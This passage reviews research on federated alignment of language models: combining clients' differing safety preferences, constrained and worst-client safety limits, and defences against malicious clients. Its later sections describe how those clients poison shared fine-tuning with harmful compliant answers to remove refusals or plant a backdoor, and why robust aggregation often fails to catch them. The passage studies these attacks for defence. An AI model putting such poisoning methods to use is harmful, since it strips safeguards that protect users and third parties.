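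The evidence for grouping is mixed. For summaries of Reddit posts, they divided a public dataset into 53 clients, one for each person who had compared summaries. A judge model then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones:

| Method | Gemma-2B, wins | LLaMA-2-7B, wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| DPO on the clients, then averaging | 49.0% | 77.0% |
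| FedBis, 0.5-billion-parameter selector | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors of that size | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBis, 2-billion-parameter selector | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors of that size | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| FedBis, 7-billion-parameter selector | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors of that size | 81.9% | 90.8% |

Each language model got its best result with a single selector, and Gemma did best with the smallest one. Wu and colleagues attribute FedBiscuit's weak results to the data. The people who compared the summaries had met periodically to agree on standards, which left little disagreement for the groups to capture.

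The experiment on general questions used 200 simulated clients with data from different Reddit topics and compared the models' answers with GPT-4's. The LLaMA model won 4.8 percent of comparisons before training, at most 5.3 percent with FedBis, and at most 5.6 percent with FedBiscuit, each with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Gemma's best result came from FedBis, which raised its win rate from 2.4 to 4.6 percent. These differences are too small to establish that grouping helps.

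The best scores came on prompts from SafeRLHF, a public collection for safety training. But the selectors that chose between the answers were trained on how many likes answers received on Reddit. A popular answer to a dangerous question isn't necessarily safe, and a win rate against GPT-4 would not show whether it is.

Majority voting also does little to protect a cautious minority. If three of nine clients put safety first and the server trains three selectors, the cautious clients can control at most one vote, and the other two selectors outvote them on every contested pair. If only two clients are cautious, the rule on group sizes adds a permissive client to their group, and they may lose even that vote. Averaging parameters at least moves the compromise in the minority's direction, whereas a minority may have no effect on a majority vote until it controls two of the three selectors.

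### Personal reward models from a shared start

If clients want opposite things, each can have its own reward model. Most clients have too little data to train one from scratch, so clients usually train a starting model together, and each then adjusts it locally. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that one shared starting model was usually enough, and often better than a separate one for each group of similar clients.

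They created 40 clients in four groups that differed in whether they preferred simple or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. With ten clients in each group, the accuracy of the reward models, which had 0.5 billion parameters, was:

| Starting model | Before local training | After 10 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on pooled data | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| Separate model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
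| One model, trained with FedAvg | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The federated model was no better than guessing at first, but ten steps later it was at least as good as the separate models. Every client had to learn to judge, for example, how advanced an answer was, and the clients disagreed only about whether more advanced answers were better. A client's reward can be written as s·d, where d measures how advanced the answer is and s is +1 for some clients and −1 for others. Averaging the clients' models preserves d, which they all learned, but cancels the values of s. Each client then only has to relearn its own s.

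*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, an earlier dissertation by the first author, found that this advantage depends on the number of local training steps between averages. With one step, the federated model was no better as a starting point than the model trained on pooled data. The gap widened as the number of steps rose to 30. The earlier advice to average often therefore applies to a final shared model, while longer local training can produce a better starting point.

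Cancellation works poorly when one side is much larger. When Kim, Cho and colleagues changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, the shared model fit the majority's preferences. Its accuracy was 61.80 percent before local training and 61.75 percent after ten steps. In their remedy, FedGD, the server groups clients with similar preferences, then trains a single model on an equal number of clients from each group. This raised accuracy after ten steps to 92.35 percent. Ordinary FedAvg reached 90.55 percent when run for twice as many rounds, so unequal groups mostly slow it down rather than prevent it from working.

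The benefits were smaller with real people. The researchers used comparisons of Reddit summaries by 34 human annotators and gave each client 240 local steps. Average accuracy was 54.6 percent for clients that trained alone, 57.1 percent with FedBiscuit's grouped starting models, 63.0 percent with FedAvg and 64.4 percent with FedGD. Each annotator's test had 50 comparisons, so FedGD's lead over FedAvg was about 24 answers out of 1,700, from a single run. With a larger model, Gemma-2B, the scores were 67.7 percent for clients alone, 71.5 percent for FedAvg and 72.4 percent for FedGD. Sharing a starting model clearly helped, but most of the evidence for correcting group sizes comes from the artificial clients.

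None of these preferences concerned safety. The theory implies that if half the clients reward refusals and half penalise them, the shared model can recognise refusals but does not consistently reward or penalise them, and a few local training steps will make it do either. Where all clients agree, as they do about poisoners, the preference should survive averaging. Later local training could still weaken it, just as harmless data weakened refusals in the single-party experiments. A reward model doesn't answer users, so each client still has to train a language model on it or use it to choose between several answers.

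### One model that adapts to each client

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* presents FedVPA-GP, which stores each client's preferences outside the main model. From a client's comparisons, a small network infers a vector z of 32 numbers that describes what the client tends to prefer. A shared selector then adjusts its judgement accordingly:

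score for each option = basic score + f(z)

The function f is another small network, which all clients train together. The server trains one language model that also receives z, so it can answer differently for different clients.

The main difficulty is that a client with few comparisons, all about helpfulness or all about harmlessness, may learn a vector z that looks like everyone else's and is therefore meaningless. To counter this, FedVPA-GP has each client use the other clients' vectors as a guide to plausible values and learn which clients resemble it. The server also sorts the vectors into two equal groups and pulls each group towards its own reference point, which keeps the vectors of the two kinds of client distinct. This adds 256 bytes to what a client sends each round and makes a round take about 18 percent longer than with federated DPO.

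With the ten simulated clients described earlier, split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness data, the results were:

| Model and method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B, FedBiscuit | 48.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, FedVPA-GP | 66.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-2B, FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-2B, FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% |

The model no longer had to settle on one compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, and both scores rose. With 100 clients, each with less data, the Gemma model still had win rates of 60.2 percent on helpfulness and 92.5 percent on harmlessness. In a separate test, FedVPA-GP also worked for clients that had not taken part in training. It inferred their vectors from their own data without changing the model, and the scores fell by only two or three points. When only two in ten clients held harmlessness data, the Qwen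 model had a harmlessness win rate of 87.2 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for FedBiscuit.

These results are win rates against a baseline, not refusal rates. The main results also don't show how the model answers a harmful request when it uses the vector of a client that has only rewarded helpfulness. Separating preferences could do the most damage in that case. The paper warns that extreme personalisation could reinforce users' harmful biases and that any deployment would need safety guardrails.

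### Which preferences can vary

Reading level, humour and length can safely vary between clients, because a client's choice about them mainly affects its own users. The same is largely true of many of the survey opinions, although a model that tells each group what it already believes has its own drawbacks. Refusing to help a poisoner is different, because the victim is usually not a user of any client's service. Such a victim has no score to send, so no aggregation rule will count their interests unless a client happens to represent them.

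The paracetamol question lies between these cases. The pharmacists' supplier can reasonably offer full answers if only pharmacists can use its version of the assistant. If anyone can use it, a pupil whose question is refused by the tutoring company's version can ask the supplier's version instead. Whether this preference can vary between clients therefore depends more on who has access to each version than on the training method.

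If clients want a safety property to stay fixed, they should keep it out of the scores they combine. Under the average, the short harmful answer beat the full one because its brevity made up for its harm, and any rule that works with total scores allows this kind of trade-off. The server can instead discard answers that cross a hard limit before it combines any scores. Once the harmful answer is removed, the average favours the refusal and the minimum favours the full answer, and the three organisations could accept either.

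Personal models need the same limits after their local training, which the server doesn't control. In a consortium with 40 personal models, someone has to test all 40 instead of one. A design like FedVPA-GP makes this easier, because the server holds the only language model and can run the same harmful requests with every client's vector. The server should also try vectors that no current client uses, since a new client may have one of them.

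## Setting a minimum level of safety for every client

Clients who disagree about how much safety matters can still agree on a minimum, either as a weight floor or as an outcome constraint. A weight floor is the lowest weight that any client may give to safety in its training objective. An outcome constraint limits the trained model's harmful behaviour, whatever weights the clients used. A weight floor is easier to build into the software, but it doesn't directly limit how the trained model behaves.

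### What a weight floor guarantees

Take the one-parameter model again, where a lower x is safer, and suppose every client must end at x ≤ 0.3. Rearranging the formula for a client's local optimum gives the smallest safety weight that achieves this:

w ≥ 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3a)

The answer depends heavily on a, the steepness of the safety penalty compared with the helpfulness penalty.

| a | Lowest weight that keeps x ≤ 0.3 | x for a client with a weight of 0.5 |
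|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

A floor therefore means nothing until the clients fix the scales of their rewards. A client could weaken the floor by accident if it switched to a safety reward model with a narrower range of scores. If the switch reduces a from 4 to 2, a client with a weight of 0.37 ends at 0.46 instead of 0.30.

With a fixed at 4, a floor of 0.37 affects only one of the three organisations, the pharmacists' supplier, whose safety weight is 0.22. Under data-size shares, the floor lowers the result of joint training from 0.35 to 0.27, which meets the limit. An outcome constraint would have lowered it only to 0.30, keeping a little more helpfulness. Under equal shares, joint training reaches 0.25 without a floor, which is already within the limit. Adding the floor still lowers x to 0.21, so the pharmacists lose helpfulness.

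When clients recompute their weights during training, as in FIRM, a preference vector acts as a soft floor. It makes a low safety weight more costly without ruling it out. A hard floor f would enter the weight problem as one more condition:

minimise ‖w_s g_s + w_h g_h‖² + β(w_s² + w_h²), with w_s + w_h = 1, w_s ≥ f and w_h ≥ 0

Here s stands for safety and h for helpfulness. With two objectives, the client can solve the problem as before and raise the safety weight to the floor f if it comes out lower. With three or more, raising the safety weight and rescaling the others does not generally give the minimum, so the client has to include the floor as a constraint when it solves the problem.

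The hard floor fixes one weakness of MGDA, which without a floor accepts every x from 0 to 1 as a solution in the one-parameter model. With a floor of 0.37 and no penalty, MGDA stops only at values of x up to 0.30 when a = 4, and up to 0.63 when a = 1. But a floor does not make every training step safe. In the earlier example where FIRM's penalty made the model slightly less safe, the safety weight was already 0.65, so a floor of 0.5 would not have changed it. Preventing the loss would have required a weight above 0.71.

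### Putting a price on harm

An outcome constraint for a language model usually has this form:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm cost ≤ τ

The cost comes from a cost model, a network that scores how harmful an answer is, and τ is the limit. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 on which most later work builds, trains the cost model and the helpfulness reward model on separate human judgements. It then trains the language model to maximise

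helpfulness − λ · (cost − τ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes harm. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost exceeds τ and lowers it when the cost is below τ, though never below zero.

In the one-parameter model, suppose the safety loss is x² and its limit is 0.09, so x can be at most 0.3. With weight λ on the safety loss, the model settles at x = 1/(1 + λ), so the algorithm raises λ until it reaches 2.33. If the safety loss were 4x² and the limit 0.36, λ would settle at 0.58 and the model would still end at x = 0.3. In both cases, the algorithm finds the weight that the clients would otherwise have had to guess.

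*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, a binary search is enough to find the right value of λ, the weight on the safety penalty. This works because, for an ideally trained model, average harm never increases as λ rises. Harm falls fastest when the possible answers to a prompt differ widely in how harmful they are. If all of them are equally harmful, no value of λ helps.

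Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. In its best-supported version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the software picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times its harmfulness score. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search set λ to 0.6. Lower values let harmfulness exceed the limit, and higher ones sacrificed helpfulness unnecessarily. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, it found little difference between λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the models that scored the two separately. That may be right, but it also means that a model's answers can meet the limit by one measure while hardly changing by another.

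LARA could suit a consortium that wants to keep one shared model, because the server could weight safety differently for each client without retraining. Fully trained models did better than LARA in the same experiments, though, and Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best.

Adjusting the penalty for exceeding a safety limit is harder while the model is still training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the limit allows the first answer at most 30 percent of the time. The best solution is to give the first answer exactly 30 percent of the time, but ordinary updates swing around that rate and never settle. The penalty keeps rising while the model is over the limit, so by the time the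 model complies, the penalty is too high and pushes the rate lower than necessary. The usual guarantees cover the average over all of training, but a project releases the final model.

To prevent this, they adjust the penalty for unsafe outputs using twice the latest excess over the safety limit minus the previous excess. If the excess has just fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the formula gives −0.2, so the penalty starts falling before the model overshoots. They tested this on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 27,000 training prompts. Their version met the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety than ordinary updates. But they had deliberately chosen large step sizes that make ordinary updates unstable, so the test shows that the method tolerates poor settings, not that it has an advantage over a well-tuned run.

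The same paper combines hard and soft objectives in a single problem. The model maximises

w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K + λ₁(s₁ − b₁) + … + λ_J(s_J − b_J)

The r terms are rewards for soft aims, with ordinary objective weights. Each s is a score that must reach a minimum b and has its own multiplier. This would suit the three organisations, which could weight completeness and brevity differently while all accepting the same limit on harm.

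The theory requires that some model can meet every limit with room to spare. For example, the tutoring company might set a maximum rate of harmful answers, and the pharmacists' supplier a maximum rate of needless refusals. If no model can satisfy both, the penalties for exceeding the limits keep rising and training never converges. The experiment had only one soft aim and one hard limit, and it was not federated.

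### Fixed penalties

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid adjusting the price at all. They use a fixed penalty that applies only when the model breaks the limit:

helpfulness − λ · max(0, cost − τ)

In the one-parameter model, any λ of 2.33 or more gives exactly x = 0.3, so the operator only has to choose a large enough λ. A fixed penalty of 10 on all harm, including harm below the limit, would instead push x down to 0.09.

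Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. Solving a constrained problem is equivalent to training against the worst-case penalty weight in a set, provided the set includes the right weight. With a single constraint and weights from 0 to some maximum, that worst case is exactly the rectified penalty. Their test on a small language model, with 70 million parameters, showed that training converged but not that the model was safe.

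Pandit and colleagues state that the average cost exceeds τ by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where all rewards lie between −R and R. This minimum for λ can be too low. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15, while another has a reward of −1 and just meets the limit. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, their condition allows λ = 10. The first answer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second scores −1, so the model chooses the first and exceeds the limit by more than 0.1. Doubling the minimum to 2R/ε restores the guarantee, though R/ε is enough if rewards are never negative.

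In practice this hardly matters, because Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without calculating R. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best possible model. As they acknowledge, it covers only the average cost, so it can hold even if the model gives a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF's on harmlessness 677 times, lost 455 times and tied 40 times. On helpfulness, it won 602 times and lost 503. They changed both the penalty and the cost model, so these results don't show how much the penalty contributed. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 14 of their model's answers were unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Those counts come from the same cost model used to train their model, so they are much weaker evidence than the human comparisons.

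The experiments provide more evidence about cost models. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons, so the model learns to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the older cost model classified only 94 as safe. A new one, trained on labels alone, classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those.

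The new cost model also accepted some unsafe answers. Of the 898 answers it accepted from the model trained with it, the experts considered 56 (6 percent) unsafe. A consortium that wanted at most 1 percent harmful answers could not verify that it had met this limit with such a cost model alone.

### Requiring statistical confidence

A measured average cost below τ may be due to chance, especially if the test is small. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* with a two-stage method called HC-RLHF. During training, the average cost plus a safety margin must stay below τ. The margin grows with the variation in costs and the confidence required. The algorithm then tests the trained model's safety on prompts kept out of training. If an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is above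 τ, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

For example, let the cost be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so that the average cost is the rate of harmful answers. Suppose the limit is 2 percent and the clients accept a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model. If 6 of 400 answers are harmful, the measured rate is 1.5 percent, but the upper bound is about 2.3 percent, so the model fails. If 30 of 2,000 answers are harmful, the measured rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 1.85 percent, so the model passes.

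These bounds use Student's t-test, which treats the measured average as normally distributed. This approximation can be poor when harmful answers are rare. The paper also offers Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids that assumption but requires many more test prompts. Under that inequality, a model whose measured rate is 1.5 percent would need about 46,000 prompts to pass.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of this would be about 4 percent, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. In another experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though with only one trial per limit.

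A limit of 0 also doesn't necessarily separate harmless answers from harmful ones in HC-RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons just as well. Safe RLHF adds a term to its training to set this boundary at zero. A consortium that wants to state its limit as a rate of harmful answers needs labels for which answers are harmful, as well as comparisons.

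The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it no longer holds if users change their questions or find new jailbreaks. In a federation, the test has to use the combined model.

### Protecting the worst-served client

Clients that share one model can still see different rates of harmful answers, because their users ask different things. If the rates for three clients are 0.5, 0.5 and 5 percent, the model meets an average limit of 2 percent, even though the third client's users receive harmful answers ten times as often as the others'. If the third client is the tutoring company and the server weights the rates by data size, the average is only 0.95 percent.

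A worst-client constraint requires every client's rate to stay below the limit. With Lagrange multipliers, the server would need a separate multiplier for each client, and the multipliers for clients that miss rounds would go out of date. This is a serious problem when the clients are phones, but less so when they are three companies that take part in every round.

*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method without multipliers. At the start of each round, every client tests the shared model on its own data and sends the server its loss on the main task and its cost relative to the limit. The server then computes a softmax-weighted average of the costs, in which client i's weight is proportional to e^(αgᵢ), where gᵢ is its cost. The clients with the highest costs therefore get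 the most weight.

If the weighted average is within the limit, all clients train on the main task in that round. Otherwise, they all train to reduce the cost. When the server combines their updates, it again gives more weight to the clients with the highest loss if they trained on the main task, or the highest cost if they trained to reduce it.

For the three rates above, the choice of α makes a large difference:

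| α, per percentage point | Client weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 4.9% |

With α = 0 the model just passes, and with either of the other values the clients switch to reducing harm. If the clients report their rates as fractions, such as 0.05 for 5 percent, α must be 100 times as large to have the same effect. A very large α can also make training swing back and forth, because the worst client may change from round to round.

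Luo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method comes within a chosen tolerance of both the best achievable worst-client loss and the limit on worst-client cost. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many rounds and four times as many test samples per round. When only some clients take part in a round, the worst one may be missing, which adds an error that shrinks as more clients take part. The proof assumes convex losses and costs, which language models don't have.

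In a test on breast cancer data divided among 20 clients, training with an average constraint kept the average within the limit, but the worst client repeatedly exceeded its limit. The softmax method kept both within their limits. The task used a simple convex model, which fits the theory but is very different from language-model training.

The reinforcement learning test used CartPole, a simulation in which software balances a pole on a moving cart. Of the ten clients, four had Earth's gravity, three had Mars's and three had Jupiter's. The software received a penalty whenever the cart entered a forbidden zone or the pole tilted more than 6 degrees. Averaged over five runs, the worst-case violation score was 306.6 with the softmax method, 19 percent lower than the 379.2 with a method that constrained only the average. The difference in reward between the two methods was small compared with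 the variation between runs. The remaining violations were still large, so the paper's statement that the method keeps the most vulnerable clients within their safety limits is stronger than these results support.

Applying a worst-client limit to language models would also require larger tests. Suppose the limit is 2 percent, and ten clients, each with a true harmful-answer rate of 1 percent, test the model on 200 prompts each. The chance that at least one client measures a rate above the limit is about 41 percent. Each such false alarm would make all ten clients use a round to reduce harm that is already low enough.

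### When compliant clients make a compliant model

A consortium might prefer to have each client check its own copy and assume that the average of compliant copies also complies. This assumption is correct in the one-parameter model, because the average of numbers between 0 and 0.3 is also between 0 and 0.3. It also holds with many parameters if the safe region is convex, meaning that every model on the straight line between any two safe models is also safe.

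It has not been proved that when every client's language model meets a cost limit, the model FedAvg makes from them will meet it too. The theory behind LARA establishes a similar property. Average cost is linear in the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers, so if the server picked one client's model at random for each question, the average cost would be the average of the clients' costs and would meet any limit that they all met. But FedAvg averages parameters, not answer probabilities, and Liu and colleagues note that the relationship between a model's parameters and its behaviour is typically not convex.

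Averaging models that each meet a safety limit can produce one that exceeds it. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, its harm is u × v, and the limit is 0.1. One client returns u = 1 and v = 0, and the other returns u = 0 and v = 1, so both have zero harm. Their average is u = 0.5 and v = 0.5, which has a harm of 0.25. LoRA adapters are also products of two matrices, so if a server averages each matrix separately, two adapters that each change nothing can average to one that changes the model. The server can avoid this by multiplying each client's matrices together before averaging, but the rest of the network is still nonlinear, so the averaged model can still exceed the limit.

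The danger is smaller when the clients' models are close together. If harm is a smooth function H of the parameters and never curves downwards more sharply than some number L, then

H(average) ≤ Σₖ pₖH(θₖ) + (L/2) · Σₖ pₖ‖θₖ − average‖²

The first term is the average of the clients' own harm levels, weighted by each client's share pₖ. The second is the most that averaging can add. In the example with u and v, L is 1 and the second term is exactly 0.25. Halving the clients' distance from their average divides this term by four, so fewer local steps per round should help. But nobody can calculate a safe distance this way for a real model, because L is unknown.

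The merged pairs of Llama2 models that gave no harmful answers don't show that the safe region is convex. The clients could leave a margin by using a stricter limit for their own copies, but without L they would have to find the size of the margin by experiment.

Requiring every copy to comply can also be stricter than necessary. In the one-parameter model with a = 4, the pharmacists' supplier ends at 0.47 when it trains alone, well over the limit, but the equal-share average of the three organisations is 0.28. The server should therefore apply the limit to the combined model after each round and keep the last version that passed in case a later one fails.

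## Screening out poisoned updates and repairing the combined model

If a client is deliberately training on harmful answers, going back to the last version that passed a safety test helps only briefly, because that client will damage the next version too. The server can try to keep poisoned updates out of the average, or it can average everything and then retrain the combined model to refuse harmful requests again. Both approaches have worked in small simulations, and retraining depends less on the clients' honesty.

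### How much damage a minority can do

In the studies below, a minority of clients trains on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. These clients otherwise follow the rules by starting from the shared model, training it for the agreed number of steps and returning an ordinary-looking update. They want a combined model that helps with harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally. The server is honest and has access to every update, but not to the data or the identities of the malicious clients. Real attackers might break the rules, so a defence that works in these experiments could fail against them.

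Ye, Chai and colleagues simulated ten clients, three of them malicious, that trained Llama2-7B for 100 rounds. Each client held 500 examples, and the honest clients' examples came from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The server picked three clients at random in each round. After training, a judge model rated the safety of the combined model's answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench. The share rated safe, the judged safety rate, was 66 percent without attackers. It fell to 26 percent when the attackers used one collection of harmful answers (set A) and to 11 percent when they used another (set B).

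The attack hardly changed the model's helpfulness, so a consortium that tested only for usefulness would have missed it. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary questions on a ten-point scale, the model scored 4.19 without the attack, 4.14 with set A and 4.19 with set B.

A single attacker can do much of this damage. Ye and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with honest data from WildChat, another collection of conversations, and counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. The refusal rate was 79 percent without attackers, 55 percent with one malicious client in ten, 36 percent with two and 34 percent with four.

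*Safe-FedLLM*, by Tao, Tian and colleagues, reports similar losses in newer models. When 20 percent of clients were malicious, the judged safety rate fell from 76 to 21 percent for Llama3.1-8B and from 96 to 67 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. With 30 percent malicious clients, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell to 44 percent.

Models that already have thorough safety training are also vulnerable. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started with four aligned models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 4 percent of harmful requests. Fifteen clients, one or five of them malicious, trained the models on medical exam questions or mathematics. In most runs with LoRA adapters, which contained less than 1 percent of the model's parameters, the harmful-answer rate passed 70 percent within 20 rounds. With two smaller kinds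 of adapter, which contained less than 0.01 percent of the parameters, the rate typically ended between 40 and 60 percent. Those adapters also learned the medical task less reliably, so shrinking the adapter provides some safety but makes it harder for clients to teach the model what they want.

These attacks worked faster than the ones on Llama2-7B partly because training used five times as many local steps per round and a learning rate 20 times as high. A consortium that chooses settings like these to finish in fewer rounds also gives an attacker more influence in each round.

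The damage can also persist after the attackers leave. In another experiment by Li, Ngai and colleagues, three malicious clients took part for the first five rounds, and harmful-answer rates rose as high as 57 percent on AdvBench and 65 percent on JailbreakBench, a similar test. The attackers then left and nine honest clients continued for several rounds, but the rates hardly changed. The server therefore has to do more than expel a malicious client. It also has to return to a version from before the attack or repair the current one.

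### Why the median and Krum give little protection

Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with something that a few extreme updates can't move far. Suppose four honest clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker returns 10. The average is 2.84, but the median is 1.1. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is also 1.1. Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total.

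If the attacker returns 1.15 instead of 10, none of these rules has an outlier to remove. Ye and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens with language models, because honest and malicious clients both train for direct, detailed answers. In image recognition, by contrast, an attacker who labels cats as dogs pulls the model in the opposite direction from the honest clients.

They tested six rules on the attacks with LMSYS-Chat data:

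| Aggregation rule | Judged safety, set A | Judged safety, set B |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| FedAvg | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| Median | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 9.6% |
| Krum | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| DnC | 25.4% | 12.1% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 12.1% |
| Residual | 23.7% | 10.2% |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the clients whose updates lie furthest out along it. FoolsGold gives less influence to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, since one attacker may control several clients. Residual gives less weight to values that lie far from a line fitted to all the clients' values.

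The largest improvement in the table is 5 points, after an attack that had lowered the score by 55. The paper's abstract gives the largest improvement as 4 points, which is slightly below the judge's figure and far below the figure from the phrase search. Measured by phrase search, DnC raised safety from 31 to 46 percent in one setting with WildChat data, still far below the 79 percent without an attack.

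The experiment's design also put these rules at a disadvantage. When a server draws three clients from a pool of seven honest and three malicious ones, the malicious clients are in the majority 18 percent of the time, and no rule that depends on an honest majority can work in those rounds. Krum has a theoretical guarantee against one attacker only when a round includes at least five clients, so the three organisations with the shared assistant could not rely on that guarantee even if all of them took part every time.

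Small rounds can't be the whole explanation, however, because Li, Ngai and colleagues had all 15 clients take part in every round, only three of them malicious, and the median still failed. They trained Phi-3.5-Mini, which had an initial harmful-answer rate of 1.3 percent on AdvBench. After 20 rounds, the rates were:

| Honest clients' data | Plain average | Median | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
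| Medicine only | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics only | 49.5% | 40.5% | 85.5% | 3.0% |
| Half medicine, half mathematics | 77.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering limits the length of each update, sorts the clients into two groups by how similar their updates are, and keeps only the larger group. It stopped the attack almost completely when all the honest clients had the same kind of data, so malicious updates can be distinguished from honest ones in at least some cases. It failed when half of the honest clients trained the model on medicine and the other half on mathematics.

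Group size may explain this. If the three attackers' updates resemble those of the six medical clients more than those of the six mathematics clients, the server keeps those nine clients and discards the six honest mathematics clients. The attackers' share of the average then rises from 20 to 33 percent. Li, Ngai and colleagues also attribute DnC's failure to mixed data, but DnC had already done worse than the plain average with mathematics alone, probably because it removed honest clients.

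Clients that weigh safety differently will also return dissimilar updates, so a consortium like the three organisations should expect results closer to the bottom row than the top.

Robust rules still help in some cases. In the tests by Tao and colleagues with 30 percent malicious clients and set A, DnC raised the judged safety rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 44 to 67 percent, but that of Llama3.1-8B by only 2 points. Robust rules also help against attacks that leave a more distinctive mark. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden trigger) with a fixed pattern worked 91.3 percent of the time with FedAvg, 23.4 percent with Krum and 6.8 percent with *SafeLM*'s own median filter. A server loses little by using a robust rule against broken updates and crude attacks, if it checks which clients the rule excludes.

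### Recognising harmful updates with a classifier

*Safe-FedLLM* detects harmful updates with a classifier trained on labelled examples, rather than by looking for unusual clients. Before the federation starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and records how their adapters change during training. It takes the changes in one of the two LoRA matrices throughout the model's first layer, scales them to length 1 so that only their direction counts, and fits a logistic regression to them. For each new update, the regression gives a probability that the client is training on harmful data.

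Tao and colleagues built three versions. The step-level version scores the adapter after each local step and keeps a running record for each client. The client-level version scores only the finished update. In the shadow-level version, each client trains a second adapter on its data, which serves only for detection and never enters the average. If the classifier flags a share ρ of the steps on this shadow adapter, the client's influence is multiplied by

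(1 − ρ)⁷

A client with one flagged step in ten keeps 48 percent of its influence, and a client with three keeps 8 percent. When a client with three flagged steps is in a round with two clean clients, and all have equal amounts of data, its share of the average falls from 33 to 4 percent. The server skips a round if the average multiplier drops below 0.2.

With 30 percent malicious clients and set A, Llama3.1-8B had a judged safety rate of 15 percent under FedAvg. The step-level, client-level and shadow-level versions raised it to 76, 66 and 77 percent, compared with 76 percent without attackers. The shadow-level version was also the most consistent. In the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 97 percent with the shadow-level version but below 60 percent with the other two, which did worse than DnC.

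### Why one study found a difference and the other did not

Ye and colleagues looked for malicious clients by measuring the cosine similarity between every pair of client updates, which shows how closely two updates point in the same direction. The similarities did not visibly separate honest clients from malicious ones, and the aggregation rule Krum completely excluded two honest clients. Tao and colleagues, however, separated the two groups almost perfectly on the same datasets.

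Both results can be right. Cosine similarity covers all parameters at once, so it mostly reflects the largest changes in the updates, such as learning to answer in a conversational format. Suppose every update has length 1 and harmful training shows up along only one direction, with malicious clients at +0.1 and honest clients at −0.1. The cosine similarity between an honest and a malicious client is then only 0.02 lower than between two honest ones, and ordinary differences in subject matter can easily hide that gap. A classifier that has learned this direction uses only the component along it, where +0.1 and −0.1 are easy to tell apart.

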